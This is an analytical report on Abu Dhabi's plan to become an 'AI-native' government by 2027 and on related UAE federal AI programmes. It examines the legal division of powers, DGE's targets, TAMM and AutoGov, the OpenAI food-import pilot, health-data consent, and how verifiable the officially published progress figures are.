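# Abu Dhabi's AI-native government plan and the UAE's wider AI programme

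## What the official plans say and who is responsible for them

Abu Dhabi is the largest of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its government plans to become, by 2027, what it calls the world's first "AI-native" government, meaning one with artificial intelligence built into all its systems and digital services. The Department of Government Enablement (DGE), part of the emirate's government rather than the national one, leads the work. It has a three-year plan, the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025-2027, and a budget of AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion). Residents see the results mainly in TAMM, the emirate's single app for government services.

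Abu Dhabi's AI plan is legally separate from those of the federal government and Dubai, though together they can look like one national effort. The federal government adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and is now bringing agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks themselves instead of only answering questions) into its ministries. Dubai, the other emirate with major influence in the federation, runs its own programme. The constitution is the starting point for working out who is responsible for Abu Dhabi's plan.

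### How the UAE divides power

Each emirate has its own ruler and government, and the constitution gives the federal government a fixed list of subjects. Article 120, in the English text of Constitute Project's *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*, lists the subjects that only the federation legislates on and administers, including foreign affairs, defence, immigration, education, public health and telecommunications. Article 121 adds subjects on which the federation makes the law but need not administer it, such as labour, banking, company law and the main civil and criminal codes. Articles 116 and 122 leave the rest to the emirates. Neither list includes AI or the way an emirate runs its own offices, staff and computers.

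Federal law overrides conflicting emirate law. Article 151 voids an emirate's rule to the extent that it conflicts with a valid federal one, and Article 125 obliges the emirates to carry out federal laws. But voting rules and resource wealth strengthen the larger emirates. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority, and have one vote each. Substantive decisions need five votes, which must include those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, as Simmons explains in an account of UAE federalism, so the other rulers cannot outvote either. Article 23 makes natural resources the property of the emirate that has them. Abiad (2023) cites Simmons's judgement that this ownership and the emirates' residual powers counterbalance the federation's considerable powers.

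The rulers of Abu Dhabi and Dubai also hold the top federal offices. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, Ruler of Abu Dhabi, is President of the UAE, and Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, Ruler of Dubai, is Vice President and Prime Minister. Connector's *UAE Federal Government Strategic Plan 2031 To Prioritise AI* reports that Sheikh Mohammed, in his federal role, announced a plan for the federal administration with AI at its centre. Dubai's Crown Prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, is a federal Deputy Prime Minister and was overseeing the federal agentic AI work in November 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). Abu Dhabi's Crown Prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, chairs the Executive Council, in effect the emirate's cabinet. The August 2023 issue of Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette*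 (2023) contains resolutions he signed as its chairman.

Sheikh Mohamed can therefore act in two capacities. He created DGE as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, according to the first words of Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, Mohamed bin Zayed issues*.

### Whether a federal strategy binds DGE

A federal strategy does not by itself bind the department, though a federal law would. Under Article 110, a bill goes from the Cabinet to the Federal National Council, a forty-member assembly whose objections the rulers can override, and then to the Supreme Council and the President. The Cabinet can also issue decisions, and federal authorities may supervise how the emirates carry them out. But Article 60 confines the Cabinet to federal affairs, and an emirate's internal administration is hard to describe as a federal affair.

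This is an interpretation of the text, not a court ruling, and the Federal Supreme Court would decide a real dispute. However, immigration and public health are federal subjects, so federal law applies when an emirate service handles residence permits or medical care, whatever the emirate's own strategy contains.

Abu Dhabi's own lawmakers seem to have taken the same view. Laws in the emirate open with a list of the earlier laws that the Ruler reviewed. Law No. 14 of 2023, which created DGE, lists ten, all of them laws of the emirate. The drafters did cite federal law where they thought it relevant. Law No. 13, on lost property, which appears in the same September issue of Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023), lists two federal laws beside the local ones.

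### The national strategy

The federal government launched its first AI strategy in October 2017, according to UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. One of its five themes was already to provide all government services through AI. The strategy now in force is a longer document, UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. Gulf News' *Cabinet clears 10 year artificial intelligence strategy* reported that the federal Cabinet had adopted it, and Beam AI (2025), a software vendor, dates the adoption to April 2019.

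Its aim is to make the UAE one of the leading nations in AI by 2031, and it has eight objectives:

- a reputation as a destination for AI
- AI in priority sectors such as energy, logistics and tourism
- a supportive environment for AI companies
- AI in government services
- talent and training
- research
- data and infrastructure
- governance and regulation

Most of this is economic policy. The fourth objective covers government services. Under it, the federal government plans to move tax filings, applications, compliance checks and fine payments onto digital platforms that can exchange data, which it expects to reduce errors and paperwork. It does not set a number of services, an interim date or a share of the work for AI to do. The text dates from 2018, and its examples of AI already used in government are chatbots, traffic sensors and facial recognition to detect tired drivers.

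The strategy's language on enforcement is mild. A UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, with members from every emirate, oversees the strategy across the country, but delivery depends on "cooperation from different local and federal entities", which suggests that the council cannot give those entities orders. The strategy has not lapsed, though. In June 2026 a Gulf News opinion article, *A national push is transforming how government serves citizens, businesses and society*, still treated it as the country's framework for AI.

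### The federal minister for AI

Omar Al Olama is the minister named on that strategy. He became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in October 2017, when the government created the post, and his title expanded in July 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work applications, according to the UAE Government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO*. He still held the expanded title in June 2026, when Business Today Middle East published *H.E. Omar Sultan Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His duties include improving government performance by investing in AI tools, and he chairs the AI and Blockchain Council.

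Al Olama has no formal authority over Abu Dhabi's plan. Under Law No. 14, DGE proposes the emirate's digital plans and the Executive Council approves them, without sign-off from a federal minister. His other posts are also mostly outside Abu Dhabi's institutions. The official biography, UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, lists senior positions in the federal Prime Minister's Office and in several Dubai bodies, and Milken Institute's *His Excellency Omar Sultan Al Olama* adds the directorship of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office. The only Abu Dhabi institution in the official biography is MBZUAI, the emirate's AI university, where he sits on the advisory board. He can convene Abu Dhabi's officials through the council he chairs, and presumably persuade them, but he cannot set their targets.

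### DGE and what it has promised

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) was created on 19 September 2023 by a law that merged the Department of Government Support, the Human Resources Authority, the Abu Dhabi School of Government and the Abu Dhabi Digital Authority. This is why it handles hiring and procurement as well as AI. Its remit over "digital affairs" expressly includes artificial intelligence and cloud systems. It sets standards for the emirate's other departments, reviews their digital projects, approves data links between them and can fine violators up to AED 10 million. Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab, who came from the state oil company ADNOC, has chaired it from the start, according to DGE's *Our commitment*.

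DGE announced the digital strategy on 21 January 2025, a date that bne IntelliNews' *Abu Dhabi plans AI transformation across government services by 2027* (2025) confirms. The AED 13 billion covers the three years to 2027. The targets come from Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*:

- All government operations on sovereign cloud. Cloud computing means using processing power and storage in shared data centres over a network; a sovereign cloud stays under the legal and operational control of the state that uses it. The Abu Dhabi company G42 is a main supplier.
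- All processes digitised and automated. Digitising puts a process into software. Automating it means that the software completes the steps without an official, which is a good deal harder: a fully digital application can still wait a week for someone to approve it.
- One enterprise resource planning (ERP) system for the whole government. ERP software runs an organisation's finance, purchasing and personnel from shared records. Abu Dhabi's version is ADERP.
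- More than 200 AI "solutions" across government services, a term that DGE leaves undefined.
- More than 5,000 jobs in support of Emiratisation, the policy of bringing more UAE citizens into employment.
- More than AED 24 billion added to the emirate's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces, by 2027.

All of these are labelled "AI-native", but the term's scope varies. The headline of the announcement applies it to "all digital services". The Department of Government Enablement's *About DGE* uses it to mean "embedding intelligence, automation, and data-driven decision-making across the entire public sector", which includes internal work that residents never see. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) describes it from the resident's side, as a government that anticipates needs and handles routine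 tasks automatically. These descriptions are compatible, but none includes a threshold, so people could dispute whether a government was AI-native even if it met every numerical target, and a government that missed several could still claim to be AI-native.

### The two plans side by side

| | National AI Strategy 2031 | Abu Dhabi Digital Strategy 2025-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Federal | Emirate |
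| Reach | The whole economy, including government | Mainly Abu Dhabi's government entities |
| Money | No overall budget | AED 13 billion |
| Government services | Key services on connected digital platforms; no number | 200+ AI solutions; every process digitised and automated |
| Data and computing | Shared, standardised data on secure infrastructure | All operations on sovereign cloud |
| Training | AI training for all senior government leaders; courses for residents and students | "AI for All" training for citizens |
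| Economic estimate | Up to AED 335 billion in extra output | Over AED 24 billion in GDP by 2027 |
| Oversight | AI and Blockchain Council | DGE, under the Executive Council |

Abu Dhabi's plan directly serves the national objective on government services, and partly serves those on training and data infrastructure. DGE also names MBZUAI as its partner for training and the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi research body, as its partner for large language models, which fits the national objective of tying research to practical use. Much of the rest does not overlap. DGE's targets have no detailed counterpart to the national plans for tourism, logistics and start-ups, and the shared ERP system that Abu Dhabi plans does not have one in the national strategy.

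The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) does not mention the national strategy in its launch announcement. The closest it comes to acknowledging a connection is a line in *What we do* that places its digital strategy "within the broader context of the UAE's digital policy". *Abu Dhabi to invest in $3.54 billion government digital strategy*, from the news outlet Middle East AI News, says that Abu Dhabi's plan "aligns with" the 2031 strategy. That is a fair description of the contents, but it is not evidence that anyone in Abu Dhabi worked from the federal document.

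The Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's press office, has separate pages for the national strategy and the digital strategy. *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* lists a trial of self-driving lorries and a project to find illegal dumping by satellite, both by Abu Dhabi agencies other than DGE. News about TAMM goes on the digital strategy page. So Abu Dhabi credits some of its work to the federal plan, but not DGE's.

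### Which targets anyone could check

Abu Dhabi's plan is clearer than the federal one about what the government intends, how much money is set aside and who is responsible. A plan is good evidence of these things but not of delivery, which has to be measured. The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) gave no method for measuring any of the six targets, either at the launch or when it restated them a year later in *2025 DGE highlights* (2026).

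Whether every department uses the same ERP system is close to a yes-or-no question, but other targets need more explanation. "All operations on sovereign cloud" depends on whether one counts systems, data or computing load, and on which entities are included. Law No. 14 lets the Executive Council exempt any government entity from DGE's rules, so a figure of 100 per cent could leave some entities out. The count of 200 AI solutions could rise or fall by dozens depending on whether a chatbot that answers questions for five departments is one solution or five. DGE has not explained whether the jobs target covers posts in government, posts at suppliers or both, and the AED 24 billion could be a yearly gain or a running total.

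The wording of the target also changed, from "digitising and automating 100% of processes" in January 2025 to "100 per cent end-to-end digitisation" when it was restated in January 2026. The new wording doesn't mention automation, though "end-to-end" may be meant to cover it. If not, DGE has dropped the more demanding half of the target.

The federal AED 335 billion is the only headline economic figure in either plan with a published basis. It is the extra output, calculated industry by industry from national accounts, that would result if each industry automated everything the technology of the time allowed. That makes it an upper limit rather than a forecast, but readers can see how it was calculated. Nobody outside DGE can see how the AED 24 billion was reached, and under Law No. 14 DGE itself measures how well Abu Dhabi's departments perform on digital affairs.

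## What Abu Dhabi has put into use

Residents, doctors and food inspectors already use some of the systems behind the plan, although most of its targets are hard for outsiders to check. Some of these systems depend on AI much less than the "AI-native" label suggests.

### TAMM

The TAMM app, whose name is Arabic for "consider it done", began under Ghadan 21, an earlier Abu Dhabi development programme, to bring together services that dozens of agencies had offered separately. Wesam Lootah, who heads DGE's digital arm, told Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*, that residents once had to navigate 80 websites and apps. Now they sign in with UAE Pass, the national digital identity, and can pay a traffic fine, book a doctor or renew a trade licence in one place. Bayut's *A complete guide to TAMM Abu Dhabi Government Services* lists federal bodies among the participants, such as the labour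 ministry and the identity and customs authority. The app therefore combines emirate and federal services, even though the two governments have separate AI strategies.

Each agency still has its own data and procedures, and TAMM passes requests to the right one. Mohamed Al Askar, the director general of TAMM, gave an example in Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026). A resident photographs a broken streetlight, and AI is used only to analyse the photo and sort the report, which the app then sends to the responsible agency. The agency cannot close the report until the resident confirms the repair.

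The Department of Government Enablement (2025) unveiled version 4.0 of the TAMM app on 14 October 2025. The update added document scanning, spoken guidance and an assistant that can complete many services for the user. The department prepared another version, with an AI system named GovIQ, for the GITEX technology fair in Dubai in December 2026, according to الاتحاد's *إطلاق أحدث نسخة من "تم" مدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي في "جيتكس 2026* (2026). Physical service centres remain open, and a mobile one, the TAMM Van, visits older and disabled residents at home.

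### Renewing a car registration with AutoGov

Version 4.0 introduced AutoGov, which handles routine renewals, payments and bookings for residents who have authorised it. Officials often cite car registration as an example.

Without AutoGov, the owner has to renew the registration before it expires. dubizzle's *Guide on Car Registration and Renewal in Abu Dhabi* lists the steps as paying all outstanding traffic fines, parking penalties and road tolls, then getting a technical inspection. The car also needs insurance. Fintech News Middle East reports that the insurer Shory now sells policy renewals inside TAMM, where residents can also arrange the inspection and complete the registration.

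With AutoGov, residents make their decisions once, in advance. Ruba Al Hassan, DGE's director general of strategic affairs, told Rashid that she enters her preferences and gives her consent. TAMM stores her verified details. Lootah told Yovchev that AutoGov detects when the expiry date is approaching, checks that the resident is eligible and coordinates with the agencies involved. For a car, it confirms the insurance and the inspection before the renewal goes through. "I don't ever have to think about my car registration ever again," Al Hassan said. That is a little optimistic, because someone still has to take the car to the inspection, even though software can book it.

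dubizzle's *All About TAMM Drive and Transport Service Abu Dhabi* says that AutoGov processes selected tasks with prior consent, so it works much like a direct debit. Axios writes that it pays what residents owe "without being asked", which is true of each payment, but residents must first agree to the arrangement. Al Hassan says that using it is optional. Residents who leave it off can renew manually through the app.

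Very little of this needs AI in the usual sense, because ordinary software can detect an expiry date and check a few records against fixed conditions. Getting the police, insurers and inspection centres to share those records was probably harder, and Lootah calls the challenge "primarily organisational before it is technical".

DGE did not say at the launch, or in its review of the year three months later, how many people had turned AutoGov on. It also did not explain what happens to a fine the resident would have wanted to contest. A renewal cannot go ahead until the owner has paid every fine, so an automatic system might pay a fine before the owner can contest it.

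### Checking food imports against the rules

A more ambitious system checks applications against the law. On 2 November 2026 the Abu Dhabi government and OpenAI launched the Machine-Readable Government initiative, one of four OpenAI agreements signed in the emirate that day. DGE leads the initiative, and the first pilot is with the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority. The two sides had been working together since early 2026, according to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026).

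*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the project converts selected policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read. When someone applies to import food, OpenAI's models check the application against those rules. Each assessment links to the rule behind it, and the link points to the exact clause, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026). An official then reads the assessment and makes the decision.

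Suppose an importer of coffee beans has attached the wrong certificate of origin. The system would flag the certificate and cite the clause that requires a different one, and the official could open the clause to check that it applies. This helps the official catch a rule that the model has invented or misread. It helps much less with a rule that the model has missed or that somebody converted wrongly, because then the official has no link to follow. The only way to find such errors is to run the system on cases that experienced officials have already decided and count the differences.

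Saud Al Dhawyani, who runs DGE's cloud and infrastructure operations, told an audience at GITEX in December that import clearance used to take days and now takes minutes, and that officials still make the decision (Pereira, 2026, *AI-native state*). If that is right, it is a large gain for anyone with perishable goods at a port. But he gave no average times or number of shipments, and a clearance that takes minutes leaves an official little time to think. How often officials overrule the system would be the best single indication of whether they are making the decisions or just approving the system's.

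Neither Stanciuc nor Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports how often the AI is overruled, how often it is wrong, how many applications were checked or whether a refused importer can appeal against the AI's part in the decision. Free Press Journal writes, "What exists today is a single pilot." The announcement did not list the services that would follow.

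### What the progress figures count

DGE has published many figures, but few of them measure what the 2025 strategy promised.

| Target for 2027 | Nearest official figure | Same measure? |
|---|---|---|
| 200+ AI solutions | 100+ live use cases, about 200 more in the pipeline (December 2026) | Probably, if a "use case" is a "solution" |
| All processes digitised and automated | 96% of TAMM transactions completed "autonomously" (October 2026) | No: it leaves out the government's internal work |
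| All operations on sovereign cloud | TAMM's critical data is on sovereign cloud | Only for one platform |
| One ERP system | No progress figure in DGE's January 2026 review | – |
| 5,000+ jobs and AED 24 billion in GDP | No progress figure in DGE's January 2026 review | – |

The count of use cases comes closest to an original target, though sources describe that target differently. DGE promised "solutions", The Decoder's *Abu Dhabi plans AI-native government with 200 AI systems by 2027* called them systems, and Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Abu Dhabi's race to build an AI-native government* gives the target as 200 use cases. If these terms all mean the same thing, Abu Dhabi is more than halfway to the target and needs to complete about half of its pipeline to reach it.

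The published count, however, has not changed in more than a year. In September 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025) reported over 100 use cases in more than 40 government entities. Ten days later it said it had assessed almost 400 AI solutions and deployed more than 100 of them (Department of Government Enablement, 2025). Al Dhawyani was still saying "more than 100" in December 2026, at what he called the last GITEX before the target date. Because "more than 100" could mean 101 or 199, nobody outside can tell whether the programme has stalled or how fast it is growing. Rasheed (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi would show more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026, but that isn't a count of systems in use, because exhibits at these fairs can include trials. One of the 55 projects on the government's 2025 stand was a parking pilot.

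The use cases vary widely. Lootah told Yovchev that more than 10,000 physicians use AI to view structured patient information during appointments, and that AI monitors more than 625 road cameras for hazards, with a reported detection time of three seconds per camera. Each of these may count as only one use case in the total, though either probably matters more than a dozen small chatbots.

Al Dhawyani's other December figure was about 1,200 AI-powered services on TAMM. That is close to the size of the whole catalogue, which was more than 1,150 services in January and more than 1,170 in October. The most likely explanation is that DGE now calls every service on the platform AI-powered, perhaps because the assistant can help with any of them. By that definition, adding a payment page to the app would increase the number of AI-powered services.

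The claim that AI completes nearly everything "autonomously" has a similar problem. TAMM processes more than 17 million transactions a year, and 96 per cent of that is over 16 million. Yet in January the Department of Government Enablement (2026) credited conversational AI with only 1.9 million completed cases in total. The periods may not match, but the gap is so wide that most "autonomous" transactions are probably ordinary online ones, such as topping up a parking account. In the same review, the department reported that AI resolves 95 per cent of requests and that 90 per cent are complete within a day. If both percentages describe the same requests, at least one in twenty is resolved "through AI" but takes longer than a day.

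Al Dhawyani put the number of TAMM users at about 5 million, while DGE gave the emirate's population as just over 4.1 million in January. The higher figure is possible because visitors can also use TAMM, but it doesn't show how many residents rely on the app.

DGE announced in September 2025 that over 95 per cent of the government's more than 30,000 employees had completed AI training, a measure that does not correspond to any of the six headline targets. Lootah was still giving 95 per cent a year later. Completing a course is not evidence of skill, and DGE did not publish test results with the figure. The size of the workforce is also uncertain. In July 2026 DGE announced that 35,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, were in place across the public sector (Department of Government Enablement, 2026). The latest 26,000 went to staff in just 27 entities, so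 the whole workforce may be well above 30,000. The licences are perhaps better evidence than the courses that staff have access to AI, but they do not show that staff use it.

All of these figures come from DGE or its officials, and journalists have mostly repeated them. The department also reports a 92.5 per cent satisfaction rate for TAMM, without giving the survey question or the number of respondents. In January 2026 it listed three awards for TAMM, but it did not cite an outside audit or user study then or in its September 2025 announcement. The closest thing to an outside assessment is research from the business school INSEAD, cited by Fast Company Middle East, which found that the UAE had moved beyond the pilot stage. That finding concerns the country's foundations for AI, not TAMM's accuracy.

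Abu Dhabi also has a commercial reason to present TAMM favourably. In October 2026 it launched a private company to offer the platform to other governments, according to TradeArabia's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to take government AI platform worldwide* (2026).

### Health records and consent

Malaffi, Abu Dhabi's health information exchange, raises a more serious privacy objection than AutoGov. It lets hospitals and clinics see a patient's records from other providers. Licensed facilities must join unless exempt, and those that refuse may be unable to renew their licences. Rashid reports that by August 2025 Malaffi held 3.5 billion clinical records from more than 3,000 facilities, or roughly 850 records per resident. AI uses patients' data to flag risks of diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease.

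Abu Dhabi's rules allow facilities to share records through Malaffi without the patient's written consent. Patients can ask the provider that collected their records to limit sharing. But Rashid found it unclear what permission is needed for AI to use the records later, or whether patients can refuse AI analysis and still let doctors use the records for treatment.

Patients who do not want software to predict their illnesses might have to restrict access to their medical records to prevent it, and then an emergency doctor might not see an allergy or a previous operation. Going to a different clinic would not help much, because nearly all of them have to take part. A prediction is also new information. A patient who told a doctor about chest pain did not agree to a risk score for kidney disease, and may not know that one exists.

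Joining up services strengthens the objection that residents have to rely on officials' restraint where they could have had a right to refuse. TAMM already has a health section, Sahatna, where residents manage medical records in the same app that handles their fines and licences. In September 2025 DGE described one group of its live systems as AI that "monitors citizen and resident life events" to start services without an application. AutoGov requests consent before it acts, but a system that detects a birth or a new job has to process personal data before it can offer anything. None of this shows that officials have misused health data.

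Officials have given three replies, which answer some worries better than others. Al Hassan's point that AutoGov is optional is a good one, but it does not apply to Malaffi. She also says that diagnosis and treatment stay with the doctor, "because the doctor can add context", and Lootah told Fast Company Middle East that people and institutions always remain ultimately accountable. This should reduce the harm from a wrong prediction, but it does not give the patient a say in whether one is made. Al Dhawyani said at GITEX that Abu Dhabi builds security, privacy and consent into every use case. If so, publishing the consent rule for Malaffi's AI would settle much of the argument.

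On trust, Al Hassan cited the government's record, including its handling of the pandemic, and said "when we say something, we do it". A record of keeping promises is a reason to expect the service to work, but it is weaker evidence of how the government would treat data that it had a strong reason to use for another purpose.

Early warning of kidney disease or diabetes can, however, prevent serious complications, and an exchange that left out everyone who had not signed a form would be less useful to doctors, especially in emergencies. These benefits justify sharing records for treatment by default, but not preventing patients from opting out of the AI analysis alone.

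### What the Edelman survey can show

Survey evidence seems to support the officials. In Edelman's 2026 Trust Barometer, 86 per cent of people in the UAE said they trusted the government to "do the right thing", compared with 53 per cent across the other countries surveyed, according to Rashid.

Edelman, a public relations company, runs the survey online every year. In recent editions it has asked roughly a thousand or more adults in each country to rate each institution on a nine-point scale. It counts all ratings from six to nine equally as trust.

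The UAE result needs more caution than most. The country's 2021 cybercrime law makes it an offence to publish material online that ridicules the state or damages its reputation. Answering a questionnaire is not publishing, but a high score is the safe choice for anyone who doubts that the answers are private. Most residents are also foreigners whose right to stay usually depends on a job or a sponsor. These pressures push the figure upwards by an unknown amount. Still, a good part of the 86 per cent is probably sincere, because the UAE is rich, safe and well run in many everyday respects.

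The bigger limitation is that the question covered government in general, across the whole country, so it cannot show whether people in Abu Dhabi want AI to analyse their medical records.

### Central authority and whether others could copy it

Some observers think Abu Dhabi's political system explains most of its progress. Axios argues that a royal family that controls both government and business can make changes a democracy could not replicate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life*, makes the stronger claim that the model works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state. Stanciuc's article draws on the Axios interviews, so the two sources are not independent.

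There is good evidence for the milder version. Projects that join up government often fail because departments guard their data and budgets. DGE can approve data links and fine departments that break its rules, and Malaffi is backed by the threat to a clinic's licence. Al Hassan told Rashid that visiting delegations from Europe and South Asia often ask how Abu Dhabi got everyone to cooperate. She described meetings of eight government groups that agree on the shared goal before talks begin. "There is no more fighting," she said. In a democracy, privacy regulators and opposition parties can get rules changed through some of that fighting, so its absence has drawbacks as well as benefits.

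Democracies can link government data too. Estonia, a parliamentary democracy, has connected its government databases through a shared exchange called X-Road since 2001, and for much of their data, citizens can see which authorities have looked at it. Money and size also help to explain Abu Dhabi's speed. The strategy's AED 13 billion comes to about AED 3,200, or $860, for each resident over three years, and roughly 40 government entities are far easier to bring together than the thousands in a large country. A democracy would find it hard to make data pooling compulsory with so little public debate beforehand. If TAMM Global finds a customer with an independent parliament and courts, that country's experience will be a fairer test of whether a democracy can copy the approach than anything in Abu Dhabi.

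## How federal and Dubai projects compete and coordinate with Abu Dhabi's

Abu Dhabi residents also depend on the federal government for services such as residency permits and identity cards, and anyone with a business in Dubai needs that emirate's agencies too. The federal and Dubai governments are building their own AI systems, on different timetables from Abu Dhabi's.

### AI-assisted lawmaking

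The federal government plans to use AI to help write laws. In April 2025 the Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its secretariat. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the office is to build a database connecting all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI would use the database to track how laws affect people and the economy, find gaps and contradictions, follow legislation abroad and suggest amendments. It would also help officials with research and drafting.

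Human legislators would still approve and issue regulations, as the Cabinet's secretariat confirmed in UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). If courts kept cancelling fines under one licensing rule, for example, the system could link those judgments to the relevant clause and propose new wording. An official would then have to decide whether the clause was a drafting mistake or a deliberate protection for licence holders, which the case records might not show.

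The government expects the system to speed up lawmaking "by up to 70 percent", which is ambiguous. If a law now takes ten months, cutting the time by 70 per cent leaves three months, but working 70 per cent faster leaves nearly six. The secretariat's phrase "from months to weeks" fits the first reading better. Faster drafting alone probably could not cut the time by 70 per cent. If research and drafting take half of the ten months, doing them instantly would save only 50 per cent, and the rest would have to come from shorter consultation, review and approval.

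Outside researchers worried more about reliability than speed. The Jerusalem Post reported that Vincent Straub of the University of Oxford thought the plan unusual because AI would predict which amendments the law might need, which could save money on law firms. He also warned that AI still "hallucinates", producing false or incoherent information. The law firm Boodle Hatfield's *AI & Lawmaking in the UAE* cites researchers quoted in the Financial Times, who object that a proposal can be logical to a machine and still fail in a human society. The firm sees the Federal Supreme Court as a safeguard because it can strike down unconstitutional laws, but that power does not extend to bad laws that are constitutional.

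Frequent amendment also has drawbacks. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer in Dubai, expects businesses to face more rule changes if the plan succeeds, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. The secretariat also wants to connect rules directly to government databases to enforce them immediately. A drafting error could then affect thousands of people before anyone challenged it.

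The office's clearest product so far is a white paper, which the secretariat wrote with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a G42 company, and launched at Davos in January 2026 (UAE Legislation, *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper*, 2026). The paper treats AI as an assistant and leaves final authority to human judgement, according to Nandkeolyar (*UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*). In November 2026, nineteen months after the approval, the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, still described the system as something the government was working to develop (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي*, 2026), so the 70 per cent figure remains a forecast.

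The planned database covers Abu Dhabi's laws, and officials from both local and federal bodies attended the secretariat's briefing in May 2025. But Abu Dhabi is also converting rules into machine-readable form with OpenAI. Food imports come under both federal food-safety law and emirate rules, so the two projects may encode some of the same text separately. An importer could then get different answers about the same clause from two official systems.

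### The Cabinet's AI adviser

On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved an AI system to advise ministers. According to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026), it consists of 32 specialised assistants that will analyse policies, laws and strategies, estimate their effects, review practice in other countries and make recommendations. They will also check whether ministries carry out the Cabinet's decisions.

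Sheikh Mohammed, the Prime Minister, had announced something similar in June 2025, when he said that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. Judging by their descriptions, the 32 assistants are probably the working version of that system, since they would do much the same job for the same ministers, but the two could be separate products.

The adviser's work overlaps with the Regulatory Intelligence Office's. A bill that AI helped to draft could reach ministers with an AI assessment attached. If both systems ran on the same model, they would tend to miss the same things, and the assessment would be a weaker check than it looked.

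### Half of the federal government in two years

In April 2026 the federal government announced a much larger project, to move 50 per cent of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a Vice President and the President's brother, oversees it. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out.

The government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change, their speed and their mastery of AI tools, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes Sheikh Mohammed adding "quality of implementation" to the list. Quality is the hardest of these to measure. Assessing ministers partly on speed also gives them a reason to relabel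 ordinary automation as agentic AI, so the definition of what counts towards the 50 per cent matters.

Officials have not given a single definition, and their wording has softened:

- In April they promised AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making".
- In May the aim was still models that could make decisions independently, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026).
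- By June it was "AI assistant-supported models", in Gulf News' *New Dh1m award to recognise the three most impactful AI assistants*.
- The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November has models "supported by" agentic AI.

An official who makes every decision with an assistant's help would meet the last two descriptions but not the first two.

Whether officials count services or transactions makes as much difference. Al Amir reports that federal entities completed more than 308 million transactions in a year through 1,633 digital services. Half of the services would be about 817. But if the busiest 100 handled 250 million of the transactions, converting those alone would cover 81 per cent of transactions and only 6 per cent of services. According to Zawya, the criteria that officials discussed at a June workshop included the numbers of transactions and beneficiaries, which suggests that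 they will start with the busy services, and that would be sensible under either count.

The workshop brought together 300 officials from 50 federal entities and gave each entity a 90-day deadline. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* describes the goal as a full service launch, but the three phases it lists are choosing a service, designing it and planning its implementation. An entity could therefore complete all three without having a working service. Even if every entity launched one, the 50 would be only about 3 per cent of the 1,633 services.

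The deadline is also slightly imprecise. Two years from the announcement is April 2028, but officials were still saying "within two years" in late November 2026.

### The November strategy, FedAI and Mira

On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a strategy for the project. Besides the 50 per cent, Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists these targets:

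- train 80,000 federal employees
- run at least 90 per cent of agentic AI models and systems on secure government infrastructure
- cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least 50 per cent
- improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent

The target of a 90 per cent rise in accuracy needs a definition. It makes sense if it means 90 per cent fewer errors, so that an error rate of one form in 20 would fall to one in 200. Accuracy itself could not rise by 90 per cent from a starting point of 95 per cent. Anyone checking the target would need the government to publish the error rate from before it began using the agents.

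The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities develop and run agents. Entities reach it through a single gateway, where they can find approved suppliers and solutions built by other ministries. FedAI can host open models (those that others may download and run) on state-controlled infrastructure. This gives officials an alternative to pasting government documents into online chatbots.

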